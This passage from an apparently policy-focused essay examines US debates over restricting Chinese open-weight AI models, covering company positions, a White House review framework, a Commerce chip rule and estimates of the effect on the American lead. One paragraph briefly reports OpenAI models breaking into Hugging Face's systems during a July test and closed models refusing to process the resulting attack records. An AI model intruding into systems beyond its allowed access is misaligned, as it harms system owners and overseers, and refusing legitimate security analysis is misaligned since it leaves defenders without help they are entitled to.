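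Anthropic instead wants tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Even neutral tests could keep some weights private, because a model could pass as a closed product and fail as an open one. If a model is safe only because of its safeguards, its developer can sell access and monitor the customers, but can't rely on those safeguards after publishing the weights. Keeping such a model closed may well be right, but it would also suit Anthropic, which sells only closed models.

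OpenAI's position looks contradictory. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open models, and The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report says both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. CEPA reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had advocated government guidance that would make using Chinese open models a regulatory risk. Yet OpenAI and Google, which had both initially abstained, signed the letter over the weekend of 25–26 July (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*).

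All of this is consistent with the letter, which opposes sweeping restrictions on open weights but supports "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying from closed models. A company can sign it, publish gpt-oss, and still want the government to punish Moonshot for distillation. OpenAI told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, which it didn't describe. Greg Brockman, its president, said he hadn't taken part in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but that doesn't rule out talks involving his colleagues. OpenAI may also have backed down under pressure from the rest of the industry when it signed over the weekend.

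### What the government did

The White House finished a framework for reviewing new models in early August. Developers can voluntarily submit closed models before release, but by its own terms the framework does not restrict open models once they are out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and concludes that the question of Chinese models was far from settled. The Decoder reports that the administration had backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

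Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", though "postponed" might be more accurate, since officials never ruled out sanctions. As of 15 October, the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Meanwhile, Anthropic had made Claude harder to distill, partly by stopping users from editing conversation history.

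The next important federal measure was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

### Whether a restriction would protect the lead

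The earlier example of four invented developers shows what a ban on foreign weights would do at first. Suppose C, which publishes the best open model, is Chinese and the others are American. After C's strong release, A led C by four months and led D, which had adapted C's model, by five. If the US government makes D give up that model and D has no other open model to use, D goes back to its own weak model and is 24 months behind A, while A's lead over C is still four months.

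C might slow down later if it lost sales. Assume again that effective computing grows twelvefold a year. A developer that permanently loses a fifth of its computing then falls behind by

ln(1/0.8) / ln 12 ≈ 0.09 years, or about one month

Losing half its computing would set Moonshot back a little over three months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that computing American customers pay for. American users who run K3 themselves may pay Moonshot nothing, and the company could make up some of the loss elsewhere.

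Supporters of restrictions also argue that using Chinese models helps their developers. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps their developers improve them, which leads to more adoption. This is plausible for public fixes and faster software, which any developer can pick up. But Moonshot learns little from a company that runs K3 privately, and programmers outside the United States would keep contributing despite restrictions.

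Another argument is that cheap open models take money from the leading developers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports but disputes Ball's claim that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If Ball is right, a ban could lengthen the American lead by giving Anthropic and OpenAI more to spend. But the two companies' accounts so far give no good evidence that open weights have slowed them.

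The harm to American developers is easier to see, and it depends on what else they can download. By Amazon's figures, a developer who had to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to the best American open-weight model would have lost about 50 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in November, but only 17 after Ergo was released. Some users would also lose a model for work that closed models refuse to do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, closed models refused to process the attack records, Uren writes, so Hugging Face analysed them with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

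Restricting American releases would be worse for the American lead. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The claim about China fits the evidence that the leading Chinese developers pretrain their own models, though they would lose whatever they learn from American designs.

Chip controls are better aimed, because they affect the foreign developer's next model and leave American companies free to use the current one. Amodei claims that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Kimi K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5 with far less computing power but didn't pass it, so a chip shortage may keep a good follower behind, but not far behind. The November rule is too recent to have affected any model now available. It could also encourage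 open releases, since developers short of chips lose less by publishing their weights.

China's government has the most power over future Chinese weights. Its October draft would automatically grant export licences to open releases. If Beijing started refusing those licences, Cognition could keep Kimi K3 but might never get its successor. Sharma considers this the real form of dependence, because users who already have the weights still need someone to publish the next ones.
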